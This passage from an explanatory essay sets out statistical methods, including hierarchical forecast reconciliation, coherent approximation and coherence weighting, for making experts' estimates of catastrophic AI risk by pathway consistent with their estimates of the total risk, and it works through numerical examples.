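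However, when Henrion, Fischer and Mullin asked people for ranges as well as best guesses in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration (how often the truth fell inside the stated ranges).

Decomposition seems suited to catastrophic AI risk, which is extreme and uncertain, but experiments with known answers probably overstate how much it would help. In those experiments, the researcher can supply a breakdown that is correct by definition, whereas a list of AI pathways may be incomplete and the steps in a pathway may depend on one another.

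The errors in the parts also have to be fairly independent. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, while an expert can estimate each of six factors to within a factor of 2. What happens when the expert multiplies them depends on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation between the six errors | Typical error in the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 5 |
| 0.17 | Factor of 10 |
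| 0.5 | Factor of 24 |
| 1 | Factor of 64 |

When errors in the component estimates are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Even a correlation of 0.17 between the errors is enough to remove this advantage. Correlations of that size are quite plausible, because an expert who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it at every step.

Supporters of detailed models can argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and make experts more likely to picture the same scenario. A model also shows where the risk comes from, which a single number can't. However, experts who agree about each step may still disagree about how to combine the steps. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, for example, the number of attacks doesn't depend on how profitable they are. If AI made attacks more profitable, more criminals would attack, and defenders would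 spend more on security. Someone judging the total directly might allow for both effects, though perhaps not very well.

Murray and colleagues haven't yet asked the same experts to estimate the total directly, because specialists' time is expensive. Comparing the two estimates would only show whether the methods disagree. To learn which method is more accurate, they would need to apply both to harms they can count later, such as next year's losses from a common type of fraud.

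### Are language models more coherent than people?

Researchers have begun to use AI models as forecasters, and Murray and colleagues used one in place of a panel of experts. A model is easier to test than a person because it can answer the same question hundreds of times without tiring or remembering its last answer.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths tested models with probability identities like the one Costello and Watts used on people. The models' judgments were often incoherent, and their errors resembled human ones. The models' repeated answers to the same question also varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's do.

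Paleka and colleagues generated sets of logically related forecasting questions, such as whether two events would happen, whether both would, and whether either would. Language models answered each question separately, and the researchers calculated how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. More coherent models tended to be more accurate on questions with known answers. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the tests for negations and for "A or B", even though its forecasts contain no information about the events.

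Two 2025 studies of language models' probability judgments reached somewhat different conclusions. In *Exploring the Potential for LLMs to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni gave models claims whose truth was unsettled and extracted probabilities by several standard methods. They concluded that the models of the time couldn't represent their beliefs coherently. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues gave models from five families new evidence and compared the changes in their probabilities with those the theorem requires. Larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

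These results are compatible, since models can improve and still be incoherent. The systems available in late 2026 are much more capable than any tested, so they probably contradict themselves less. None of the four studies set out to compare estimates for separate pathways to an AI catastrophe with an estimate of the total risk.

A developer could run that comparison with little effort, provided it asks each question in a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers can add them up, and the total will then match the parts even if the estimates are bad. Repeating the questions in separate conversations would also show how much of any mismatch is noise, because averaging the answers should remove most contradictions that come and go between repetitions.

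## How does hierarchical forecast reconciliation work, and does it carry over to AI risk?

Tourist boards, retailers and power companies often have forecasts for the parts that don't add up to their forecast for the whole. A tourist board, for example, may forecast figures for each region and for the whole country, usually with a separate statistical model for each. Past regional figures always add up to the past national figure, but separate forecasts typically don't, as the textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* explains. Regional data is detailed but noisy, while national data is smoother but hides local changes, so both are useful.

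Forecasters have developed methods that adjust these separate figures, called base forecasts, so that they add up. The same methods can reconcile the estimates of the reviewer who gave 2% for misuse, 3% for loss of control, 1% for an accident and 10% for any catastrophe.

### The summing matrix

A summing matrix $S$ records which figures add up to which. If the reviewer's three pathways exclude one another and cover every route to catastrophe, then

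$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{total} \\ \text{misuse} \\ \text{loss of control} \\ \text{accident} \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{S} \begin{pmatrix} \text{misuse} \\ \text{loss of control} \\ \text{accident} \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row adds up the pathways, and the other rows copy them. If $\hat y$ is the list of base forecasts, every linear method of reconciliation computes the adjusted list as

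$$\tilde y = S\,G\,\hat y$$

The matrix $G$ turns the base forecasts into new component estimates, and $S$ then adds them up. The methods differ only in their choice of $G$.

In the bottom-up method, $G$ ignores the direct estimate of the total, so the reviewer's total becomes 6%. In the top-down method, $G$ keeps the total and divides it in fixed shares. With shares of 2:3:1, the 10% becomes 3.3% for misuse, 5% for loss of control and 1.7% for an accident. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos, 2018) notes that the bottom-up method relies on a level that may be too noisy to forecast well, while the top-down method relies on a total that doesn't reflect the individual behaviour of its parts.

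Optimal reconciliation uses all the base forecasts. The standard version comes from Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. It minimises the sum of the variances of the adjusted forecasts' errors. That sum is the trace of a matrix, so forecasters call the method minimum trace, or MinT. The solution is

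$$G = (S^\top W^{-1} S)^{-1} S^\top W^{-1}$$

where $W$ contains the variances of the base forecasts' errors and the covariances between them. The method assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased, meaning that they are neither too high nor too low on average. It also requires $GS = I$, which ensures that forecasts that already add up stay as they are.

Finally, reconciliation requires a value for $W$. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) lists the usual choices. The simplest, ordinary least squares, gives every forecast the same weight. The others estimate the variances, and sometimes the covariances, from past forecast errors.

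### Repairing the reviewer's estimates

With one total and independent errors, the formula moves each figure by a share of the gap proportional to its error variance. The reviewer's total exceeds the sum of the pathways by four percentage points, so with equal weights each of the four figures moves by one point. The total falls to 9%, and the pathways rise to 3%, 4% and 2%.

If the standard deviation is 4 points for the total and 1 point for each pathway, the variances are 16, 1, 1 and 1. Reconciliation then lowers the total by 16/19 of the gap, to about 6.6%.

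| Assumed errors | Misuse | Loss of control | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reconciliation | 2% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of 1 point for the total, 4 for each pathway | 3.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Equal for all four figures | 3% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Variance of the total three times that of each pathway | 2.7% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Variance proportional to the estimate | 2.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 7.5% |
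| Standard deviation of 4 points for the total, 1 for each pathway | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Every reconciled row is coherent, and the totals range from 6.6% to 9.9%. The row with a threefold variance uses what forecasters call structural weights. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Zhang, Li and Kang, 2023) describes this common shortcut, which sets a figure's error variance in proportion to the number of bottom-level items it includes. With a single total above its components, the reconciled total is always halfway between the direct total and the sum of the components.

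With equal weights, the reconciled total depends on how finely the reviewer divides the risk. If the same 6% were spread over thirty pathways instead of three, the total would move by only 1/31 of the gap, to about 9.9%. A developer could therefore change the total just by splitting or merging pathways.

When errors are correlated, the reconciled total can fall outside the range of the two original estimates. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points for the total and 1 for each pathway, as in the last row, but the error in the total has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the sum of the pathways. The reconciled total is then about 5.8%, below both the direct estimate of 10% and the pathway sum of 6%. This happens because a direct estimate far above the sum suggests that the reviewer overrates AI risk, in which case the pathway estimates are probably too high as well. The lower figure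 may be right, but few readers would expect it from a compromise between 6% and 10%.

The original method can also produce negative probabilities. If the reviewer's overall judgment is 1% instead of 10%, the pathways add up to five percentage points more than the total, and equal weights move each figure by 1.25 points. The total becomes 2.25% and the pathways become 0.75%, 1.75% and −0.25%. Sales forecasters have the same problem, and *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation* (Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman, 2022) presents a version of the method that rules out negative values. In the reviewer's case, this version would give about 0.7% for misuse, 1.7% for loss of control and 2.3% overall, but it would set the risk of an accident to exactly zero, even though the reviewer never claimed that an accident was impossible.

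Making the variances proportional to the estimates avoids this. All three pathways then shrink by the same factor, to 0.57%, 0.86% and 0.29%, and the total rises to 1.7%. Using the same factor for each pathway seems more sensible for small probabilities, where ratios matter more than percentage points.

### What coherence guarantees

If the true values add up, reconciling with equal weights never increases the sum of squared errors, and this guarantee doesn't depend on past data. For the reviewer's original estimates, reconciliation lowers that sum by 4, whatever those true values are.

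| True values (misuse, loss of control, accident, total) | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 1%, 6% | 16 | 12 |
| 4%, 4%, 2%, 10% | 6 | 2 |

The guarantee applies to the set of estimates as a whole, so individual estimates can get worse. In the first row, the reviewer had all three pathways right, and reconciliation makes each of them wrong by a point to bring the total closer. In the second row, the reviewer had the total right, and reconciliation makes it wrong.

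This matters for a safety case because a developer usually cares most about the total. Suppose the true pathway risks are 2%, 3% and 1%, for a total of 6%, and an expert misreads 5% of remembered cases, the kind of random error that Costello and Watts describe. On average, this expert estimates 6.8%, 7.7% and 5.9% for the pathways and 10.4% for the total. Reconciliation with equal weights moves the total to 12.9%. The estimates become more accurate as a set, but the total gets worse, because the method assumes unbiased estimates and these are all too high.

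### How much accuracy does reconciliation add?

The field's main review, *Forecasting Reconciliation*, concludes that these methods ensure coherence and can also improve accuracy. Jeon and colleagues reconciled forecasts for two wind farms in Crete, covering periods from one hour to a full day. They found that accuracy improved, with larger gains for the longer periods.

Australian domestic tourism has become a standard test. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly data on nights away from home from 1998 to 2016, divided by region and purpose of travel. It compares forecasts for one to twelve months ahead before and after minimum-trace reconciliation. Coverage in the table is the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, so it should be close to 95%.

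| Level | Typical error before | Typical error after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,817 | 1,782 | 94.7% | 88.2% |
| States | 182 | 180 | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Zones | 79.8 | 79.8 | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Regions | 41.1 | 41.3 | 95.6% | 96.8% |

Reconciliation reduced the error of the national forecast by about 2%, left the error of the zone forecasts unchanged and slightly increased the error of the regional forecasts. It also made the national forecast overconfident, since outcomes fell outside the 95% interval more than twice as often as they should. In a simulation by the same researchers, coverage for the total fell from 98% to 80.5%.

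These gains are small, but the original mismatch was small too. Before reconciliation, the national forecast differed from the sum of the regional ones by 321 on average, less than a fifth of the national forecast's typical error. By contrast, the reviewer's total exceeds the sum of the pathways by two thirds. A larger mismatch leaves more room for improvement, but it also suggests there may be a cause other than ordinary forecast error, such as a missing pathway.

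Most of this evidence comes from statistical models, but *The Sum and Its Parts*, by Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, studied human forecasters. It compared direct judgments of total demand with sums of judgments for its parts. People made random errors and failed to use the information in the correlations between the parts, so which approach is more accurate depends on the kind of demand. The study is closer to expert judgment of AI risk than tourism models are, although its participants forecast quantities that had a historical record.

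### Whole distributions

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so forecasters also reconcile whole probability distributions. Jeon and colleagues draw many random values for every level, group them into complete sets, and reconcile each set separately. The reconciled sets form a distribution in which the components of every possible outcome add up to the total.

The analyst has to decide which draws belong together. Jeon and colleagues tried three methods: keeping the draws in the order the models produced them, matching the highest values with the highest, and shuffling the draws at random. Matching by rank assumes that all levels rise and fall together, while shuffling assumes that they are unrelated. For AI risk, the analyst has to decide whether a world with a high risk of misuse also has a high risk of losing control.

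Wickramasuriya proved that minimum-trace weights give the best logarithmic score, a standard measure, if the base forecasts follow a joint bell curve. But bell curves fit small probabilities badly. One with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of one percentage point puts about 16% of its probability below zero.

Some researchers build coherence into the model instead of reconciling forecasts afterwards. *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series* (Bertani, Jensen and Satopää, 2025) models all the bottom-level series together, so the totals follow automatically. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network with a penalty for any difference between the distribution of a total and the distribution of the sum of its parts. They can adjust the penalty, because forcing the forecasts to agree sometimes makes them less accurate.

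Nugteren and colleagues use a similar soft penalty in a Bayesian model, where related regions share information and the analyst can give more weight to the most important level. Giving more weight to the national total reduced its error to 1,764, about 3% below the unreconciled forecast and slightly better than minimum trace. In a simulation where the level given more weight had the worse model, this lowered overall accuracy. A developer who gives the overall risk estimate more weight because it matters most would therefore be assuming that it is also well founded.

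### Yes-or-no outcomes and proportions

Catastrophes either happen or don't, so methods for discrete outcomes look more promising. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) describes several. One family uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each combination of bottom-level outcomes by the probability that the top-level forecast gives to the resulting total, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

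This method can work well for counts, such as the number of disease cases, but it fails badly for the reviewer's estimates. The pathway estimates give a 94% chance of no catastrophe and the direct judgment gives 90%, which multiply to 84.6%. The pathway estimates for the three catastrophes are 2%, 3% and 1%, and multiplying each by the direct judgment's 10% gives 0.6% in total. Rescaling the 84.6% and 0.6% to sum to 100% puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.7%, far below both the pathway total of 6% and the direct judgment of 10%.

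The method treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, but the reviewer based both on the same evidence. Counting that evidence twice makes the system look much safer than the reviewer believes it is.

Comiskey instead combines the bottom-level distributions into one for the total, then reweights that distribution until its mean matches the direct forecast. This keeps counts non-negative and proportions between 0 and 1. In a test on weekly syphilis cases in the United States, the method scored within 1% of an established method across the whole hierarchy. Combining the state forecasts without the reweighting gave a score more than three times as bad.

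However, the approach leaves the bottom-level forecasts unchanged and keeps the mean of the total's own forecast. Applied to the reviewer's estimates, it would return 2%, 3%, 1% and 10%, so the contradiction would remain.

Another option is to convert probabilities to log-odds, which can take any value, reconcile those, and convert back. Comiskey warns that this introduces bias even if the log-odds forecasts are unbiased, but finds the bias small near 0% and 100%. It is small there in percentage points, but can be large relative to the risk of a rare catastrophe. For example, if an expert's log-odds centre on a 1% risk with a standard deviation of 1, the mean probability is about 1.6%, so converting the centre back understates the risk by more than a third. Another problem is that log-odds don't satisfy the same additive constraint as the probabilities.

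### Six coherent answers to one problem

Reconciled figures can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a poor decision. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) illustrates this with two shops. Expected demand is 40 units at the first and 60 at the second, and management sets the total at 85. Each missing unit costs 9 at the first shop and 1.5 at the second, while each unsold unit costs 1 at either. Hu and Kang divide the 85 units in six ways and calculate the expected cost of stocking the shops according to each split.

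| How the total of 85 is divided | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91 |
| Equal split | 42.5 | 42.5 | 97 |
| Reconciliation with equal weights | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123 |
| Smallest change to the forecast distribution | 28.7 | 56.3 | 141 |
| Reconciliation weighted by variance | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144 |
| Expected demand if the total turns out to be 85 | 27.5 | 57.5 | 147 |

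All six answers add up to 85, but the worst costs 61% more than the best. Weighting by variance is normally the better statistical method, yet here it costs more than equal weights, and both cost more than splitting the stock in half. Reconciliation is meant to estimate demand, and the mistake is to use its estimate as a stocking plan when shortages at the first shop are so expensive. A developer who divided a safety budget in proportion to reconciled pathway risks would make a similar mistake if some risks were much cheaper to reduce than others.

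Hu and Kang also measured the effect of adding cautious upper estimates. In quarterly Australian tourism data, they compared the 95th percentile of the national forecast with the sum of the regional 95th percentiles. The typical gap was about 1.6 times the width of the national forecast's 90% interval.

Adding upper estimates usually overstates the total, but can understate it when events are rare. In an example from Hu and Kang that closely fits AI risk, two independent events each have a 4% chance of happening, so the 95th percentile for each is zero events. The chance of at least one happening is about 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the total number of events is one. So two pathways can each pass a test at the 95% level while the system as a whole fails it.

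### No record of past errors

Minimum-trace reconciliation is most clearly useful when past errors show which forecasts deserve more weight. A tourist board can compare years of forecasts with actual visitor numbers, but AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

Forecasters have studied reconciliation with short records. Steinmeister (2024) tests minimum-trace methods and structural weights on very short series. Blagov and Krause (2026) construct a substitute for the missing error covariances from higher-frequency estimates, such as monthly estimates within a quarter. Both approaches still need some data on the quantities being forecast.

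Yes-or-no outcomes are also weak evidence of a forecast's quality. An expert who correctly gives a catastrophe a 1% annual probability will still be off from the outcome by 1 percentage point in most years and by 99 points in the rest. A developer would need roughly 320 independent deployment-years to distinguish a 6% annual risk from a 10% one with conventional statistical reliability, and about 20 to 30 catastrophes would occur in that time.

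The weights would therefore have to come from somewhere else. Disagreement among experts is one measure of uncertainty, but experts can agree and all be wrong. Accuracy on short-run questions might be another, although it did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk in the persuasion tournament. Structural weights need no data, but they assume that the total is less certain than any pathway because it covers more pathways. None of these methods gives a good reason to prefer 6.6% to 9%, so it seems more honest to report the range of totals that reasonable weights produce.

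### Pathways that overlap

Regional counts of tourist nights add up to the national total because a tourist can't spend the same night in both Sydney and Melbourne. But the probabilities of overlapping pathways add up to more than the overall risk, because one catastrophe can count under several pathways. If the reviewer drops the rule that assigns each catastrophe to one pathway, an overall estimate of 4% is coherent. Reconciliation with the summing matrix would still correct it as if it were an error, changing the pathway estimates to 1.5%, 2.5% and 0.5% and the overall estimate to 4.5%.

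One solution is to use mutually exclusive combinations of pathways as the bottom level, such as "misuse alone" and "misuse together with loss of control". Three pathways give seven combinations, and the eight sabotage pathways in Anthropic's reports would give 255. Nobody has separate estimates for that many, though methods built for expert probabilities can work with fewer estimates.

Many risk models also multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, and linear methods can't handle products. Hu and Kang show why, using unemployment as an example. Suppose a labour force is equally likely to have 100 people, 10 of them unemployed, or 200 people, 40 of them unemployed. The unemployment rates are 10% and 20%, which average 15%. But the average number of unemployed people, 25, divided by the average labour force, 150, is 16.7%.

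The averages are incoherent even though each scenario is coherent. A reconciliation method that forced the averages to fit would therefore adjust them when there was no mistake to correct. It could do the same to an expert's average estimates for attempts, success rates and successful attacks.

### Pathways missing from the list

Every sale belongs to some shop, but a catastrophe may come through a pathway that nobody has listed. The guarantee for equal weights then no longer holds. Suppose the true risks are 2%, 3% and 1%, with another 4% from unlisted pathways. The reviewer's original figures are then all correct, but reconciliation makes all four wrong by lowering the total from 10% to 9% and raising each pathway by one percentage point.

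Adding a residual to the summing matrix solves this in principle. If the reviewer doesn't estimate the residual, the 10% needs no reconciling. If the reviewer puts it at 0.5%, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points, and equal weights give component risks of 2.7%, 3.7% and 1.7%, a residual of 1.2% and a total of 9.3%. The residual, which was the smallest estimate, changes most in relative terms. It more than doubles, although the reviewer gave no reason for raising it.

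A soft penalty may suit an incomplete list better. Nugteren and colleagues tested theirs on simulated data with added measurement noise, so that even the true figures didn't add up exactly. It performed as well as minimum-trace reconciliation or slightly better. In the reviewer's case, a moderate penalty would move each figure by half a point, giving 2.5%, 3.5%, 1.5% and 9.5%. This leaves a gap of two points, which the reviewer could attribute to unlisted pathways. (The example assumes standard deviations of 1 point for each figure and 2 points for the allowed gap.)

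Nugteren and colleagues also treat leftover incoherence as a warning. When they tightened the penalty on the tourism data, the calculation did not converge, which they took as a sign that their model was misspecified. Similarly, a gap between pathway estimates and a total could prompt the reviewer to recheck the list of pathways before anyone adjusts the numbers.

### Reconciling expected harm instead

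Expected harm adds up even for overlapping pathways, as long as the analyst counts each loss once. Hu and Kang also show that, when the constraint is a simple sum, the average is the only common summary that comes out the same whether an analyst reconciles the whole distribution first or only the summary. The summing matrix therefore applies to expected harm as it does to tourism forecasts.

Suppose the reviewer expects 10,000 deaths if misuse causes a catastrophe, 100,000 if loss of control does, and 2,000 if an accident does. With the original probabilities, the expected deaths are 200, 3,000 and 20, or 3,220 in total. If the reviewer directly estimates the total at 5,000, the two figures differ by 1,780.

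| Weights | Misuse | Loss of control | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reconciliation | 200 | 3,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Equal | 645 | 3,445 | 465 | 4,555 |
| Variance proportional to the estimate | 243 | 3,650 | 24 | 3,917 |

Equal weights multiply the expected deaths from accidents by 23, which is clearly unreasonable. Expected harm can differ between pathways by factors of hundreds, so the choice of weights matters even more than for probabilities. Equal weights could still produce negative values if the direct judgment were lower than the sum.

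Past data would help even less, because the number of deaths varies so much from year to year. A 3% annual chance of 100,000 deaths means 3,000 expected deaths a year, with a standard deviation of about 17,000. Measuring each pathway in deaths also doesn't make the list of pathways complete. An unlisted pathway with a 0.1% chance of killing ten million people would add 10,000 expected deaths, three times as many as the reviewer's three pathways together.

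## How can incoherent expert probabilities be made coherent?

Forecasters developed reconciliation mainly for quantities that add up, such as regional sales. But experts also estimate the probabilities of overlapping events, negations and combinations such as "misuse together with loss of control". Statisticians and philosophers have methods for making any such set of probabilities coherent, whether it came from one expert or a panel.

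### Why coherence is worth having

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. Suppose people treat their probabilities as fair prices for bets, like the reviewer who sold tickets on each pathway to catastrophe. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can assemble a package of bets that can't lose under any outcome and be paid to take it. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no such package exists.

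Few experts would accept unlimited bets on a catastrophe, and nobody could collect on human extinction. The betting argument for coherence still has some force without real money, because it shows that an expert with incoherent probabilities values the same bet at two different prices.

De Finetti also started a second line of argument, based on accuracy. A scoring rule gives each estimate a penalty once people know what happened. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. This rule is proper, meaning that people expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, exaggerating to 65% would lower the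 expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty however events turn out. No other set beats a coherent set in this way. The better coherent set may differ from one scoring rule to another.

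For example, one reviewer gave 2% for misuse, 3% for loss of control, 1% for an accident and 10% for any catastrophe. If the pathways are mutually exclusive and the list is complete, the least-squares repair with equal weights raises the three pathway estimates to 3%, 4% and 2%, and lowers the overall estimate to 9%, their sum.

| What happens | Brier penalty before | Brier penalty after |
|---|---|---|
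| No catastrophe | 0.0114 | 0.0110 |
| Catastrophe through misuse | 1.7714 | 1.7710 |
| Catastrophe through loss of control | 1.7514 | 1.7510 |
| Catastrophe through an accident | 1.7914 | 1.7910 |

Each possible outcome can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each event that occurs. A set of probability estimates is coherent only if it is a weighted average of these lists. The weighted averages form a convex region, so moving incoherent estimates to the nearest point in that region brings them closer to every possible outcome.

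The proof by Predd and colleagues assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each estimate. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker conditions, so the case for coherence doesn't depend on that assumption.

However, the better set may be far from the truth. Suppose the true risks are 2%, 3% and 1%, for a total of 6%. The reviewer's incoherent estimates have an expected penalty only 0.0016 above the lowest possible one. A coherent expert who estimates 20%, 30%, 10% and 60% has an expected penalty 0.405 above the lowest, a gap about 250 times as large. The theorem also can't rank two coherent experts, even if one gives zero for every pathway and for the total, because neither beats the other in every outcome.

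The guarantee also requires a complete list of pathways, as in forecast reconciliation. If a catastrophe happens through an unlisted pathway, the reviewer's original figures get a penalty of 0.811 and the repaired figures get a higher penalty of 0.831.

### The nearest coherent set

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi turned this reasoning into a method, which they call the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the experts' estimates with the coherent set that changes them least. If $\hat p_i$ is an estimate of the probability of event $E_i$, the method solves

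$$\min_{p} \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2 \quad \text{such that the } p_i \text{ are coherent}$$

If several experts estimate the same event, each estimate gets its own term in the sum. When there is only one reviewer and the list of pathways is complete and mutually exclusive, the solution is the least-squares repair from forecast reconciliation. The method also works when the events have any other logical relation to one another and when experts skip questions.

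Skipped questions are a serious problem for ordinary averaging. As *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out, averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, A and B:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% |
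| B | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% |
| Both A and B | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each person's answers are coherent, but the panel's average probability for "A and B" is twice its average for B. The coherent approximation principle leaves the probability of A unchanged and moves the other two, for B and for "A and B", to 15%. A panel on AI risk will often have missing answers like these, because a biologist, for example, may not want to answer questions about cybersecurity.

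The calculation quickly becomes hard because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added basic event. Thirty events give more than a billion combinations, and Osherson and Vardi's algorithm took several hours to process a panel's forecasts about thirty events.

Predd and colleagues sped this up by repairing small groups of estimates in turn. They put each event in a group with its negation, and each combination such as "A and B" in a group with A and B. Their algorithm finds the nearest coherent values for one group, carries them over to the next, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. Each pass lowers the Brier penalty or leaves it unchanged, whatever the outcomes are. The thirty-event panel took about ten seconds on a computer of the time.

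The drawback is that coherence within each group doesn't guarantee coherence overall. Suppose an expert gives each of three events a 50% chance and says that no two of them can happen together. The expert's answers about any two of the events are coherent, since two mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of 50%, but the answers about all three are incoherent because the probabilities add up to 150%. A reviewer who compares a developer's pathways two at a time could miss the same kind of contradiction.

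### How much does repair improve accuracy?

Predd and colleagues tested their algorithm on five existing sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known. Each participant had judged 34 events, 24 of which combined two others. The table shows average Brier penalties.

| Subject of the forecasts | People | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain average of the panel | Coherent panel forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
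| Stock prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| A basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each person's own answers coherent reduced the penalty by 9% to 19%. The coherent panel forecast was 3% to 14% better than a plain average, so in most cases averaging improved the forecasts more than coherence did.

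Theory guarantees that making answers coherent lowers the Brier penalty, so only the size of these gains is an empirical finding. Answering 50% to every question, which requires no information, would have scored 0.25. The original answers about stocks and Houston scored worse than that, and still did after each person's answers were made coherent. For stocks, only the coherent panel forecast scored slightly better than 0.25.

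Predd and colleagues also used a measure without such a guarantee. It is the average probability that people gave to events that happened, minus the average for events that didn't. Repairing each person's answers raised this difference in all five sets, which is better evidence that coherence helps people tell likely events from unlikely ones. Also pooling the panel's answers brought the difference back down in four of the five sets.

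### Weighting experts by their coherence

An expert's incoherence may also indicate how much weight to give their estimates. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, using nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the panel's coherent forecast significantly more accurate.

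One of the formulas that researchers use is

$$\text{weight} = e^{-\beta \iota}$$

where $\iota$ is the distance between a person's original answers and the nearest coherent ones, and $\beta$ determines how harshly the formula treats incoherence. With $\beta = 0$, everyone gets the same weight.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports improvements of up to 30% over a plain average. In the study, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

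In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data to measure the effect of weighting alone. They first made everyone's answers coherent, then compared weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by at most 21.4%. In a second dataset, where 2,858 people were asked to work out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given, the largest reduction was 38.0%.

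The 21.4% comes from the same 58 students as the original study, and two of the researchers had worked on that study, so it is not an independent replication. The turtle data are a new test. Collins and colleagues also cite studies that extended these methods to other tasks, including *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Some early research found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues respond that those studies were too small and measured incoherence in a way that let errors in opposite directions cancel.

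Weighting worked better when the experimenters spread related statements across the session than when they showed them together. People who know that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will answer coherently even if they have forgotten what they said about Aldrin, while people who are guessing probably won't. When the statements appear side by side, anyone who understands addition can make their probabilities add up without knowing the answer.

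People can also be coherent by accident. Many answer 50% when they have no idea, and 50% for Armstrong plus 50% against him adds up to 100%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results by checking whether the estimates for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the estimate for "one of the two", because someone who always answers 50% fails that test. In the turtle experiments, four people gave 50% for everything and counted as fully coherent. With the weights that penalized incoherence most, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 on one version of the task, because they were more likely to include one of these people.

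A person's coherence on other questions was also a poor predictor of their accuracy on general knowledge questions. It predicted accuracy better on the turtle questions, which all required the same skill.

Coherence weighting should be used carefully for AI risk. About twelve of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument probably calculated their overall estimate by multiplying their probabilities for its six premises. Coherence weighting would give these forecasters full weight, even though doing this multiplication isn't evidence that they know about AI.

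The usual measure of incoherence, the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, also favours experts with low estimates. Suppose one expert gives three exclusive pathways 0.01% each and the total 1%, while another gives them 20%, 30% and 10% and the total 50%. The first expert's total differs from the sum of the pathways by a factor of 33, and the second's by a factor of 1.2. But the distance is about 0.5 percentage points for the first expert and 5 for the second. With $\beta = 10$, their weights are 0.95 and 0.61, so the weighting lowers the panel's risk estimate for no good reason.

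### Choosing a distance

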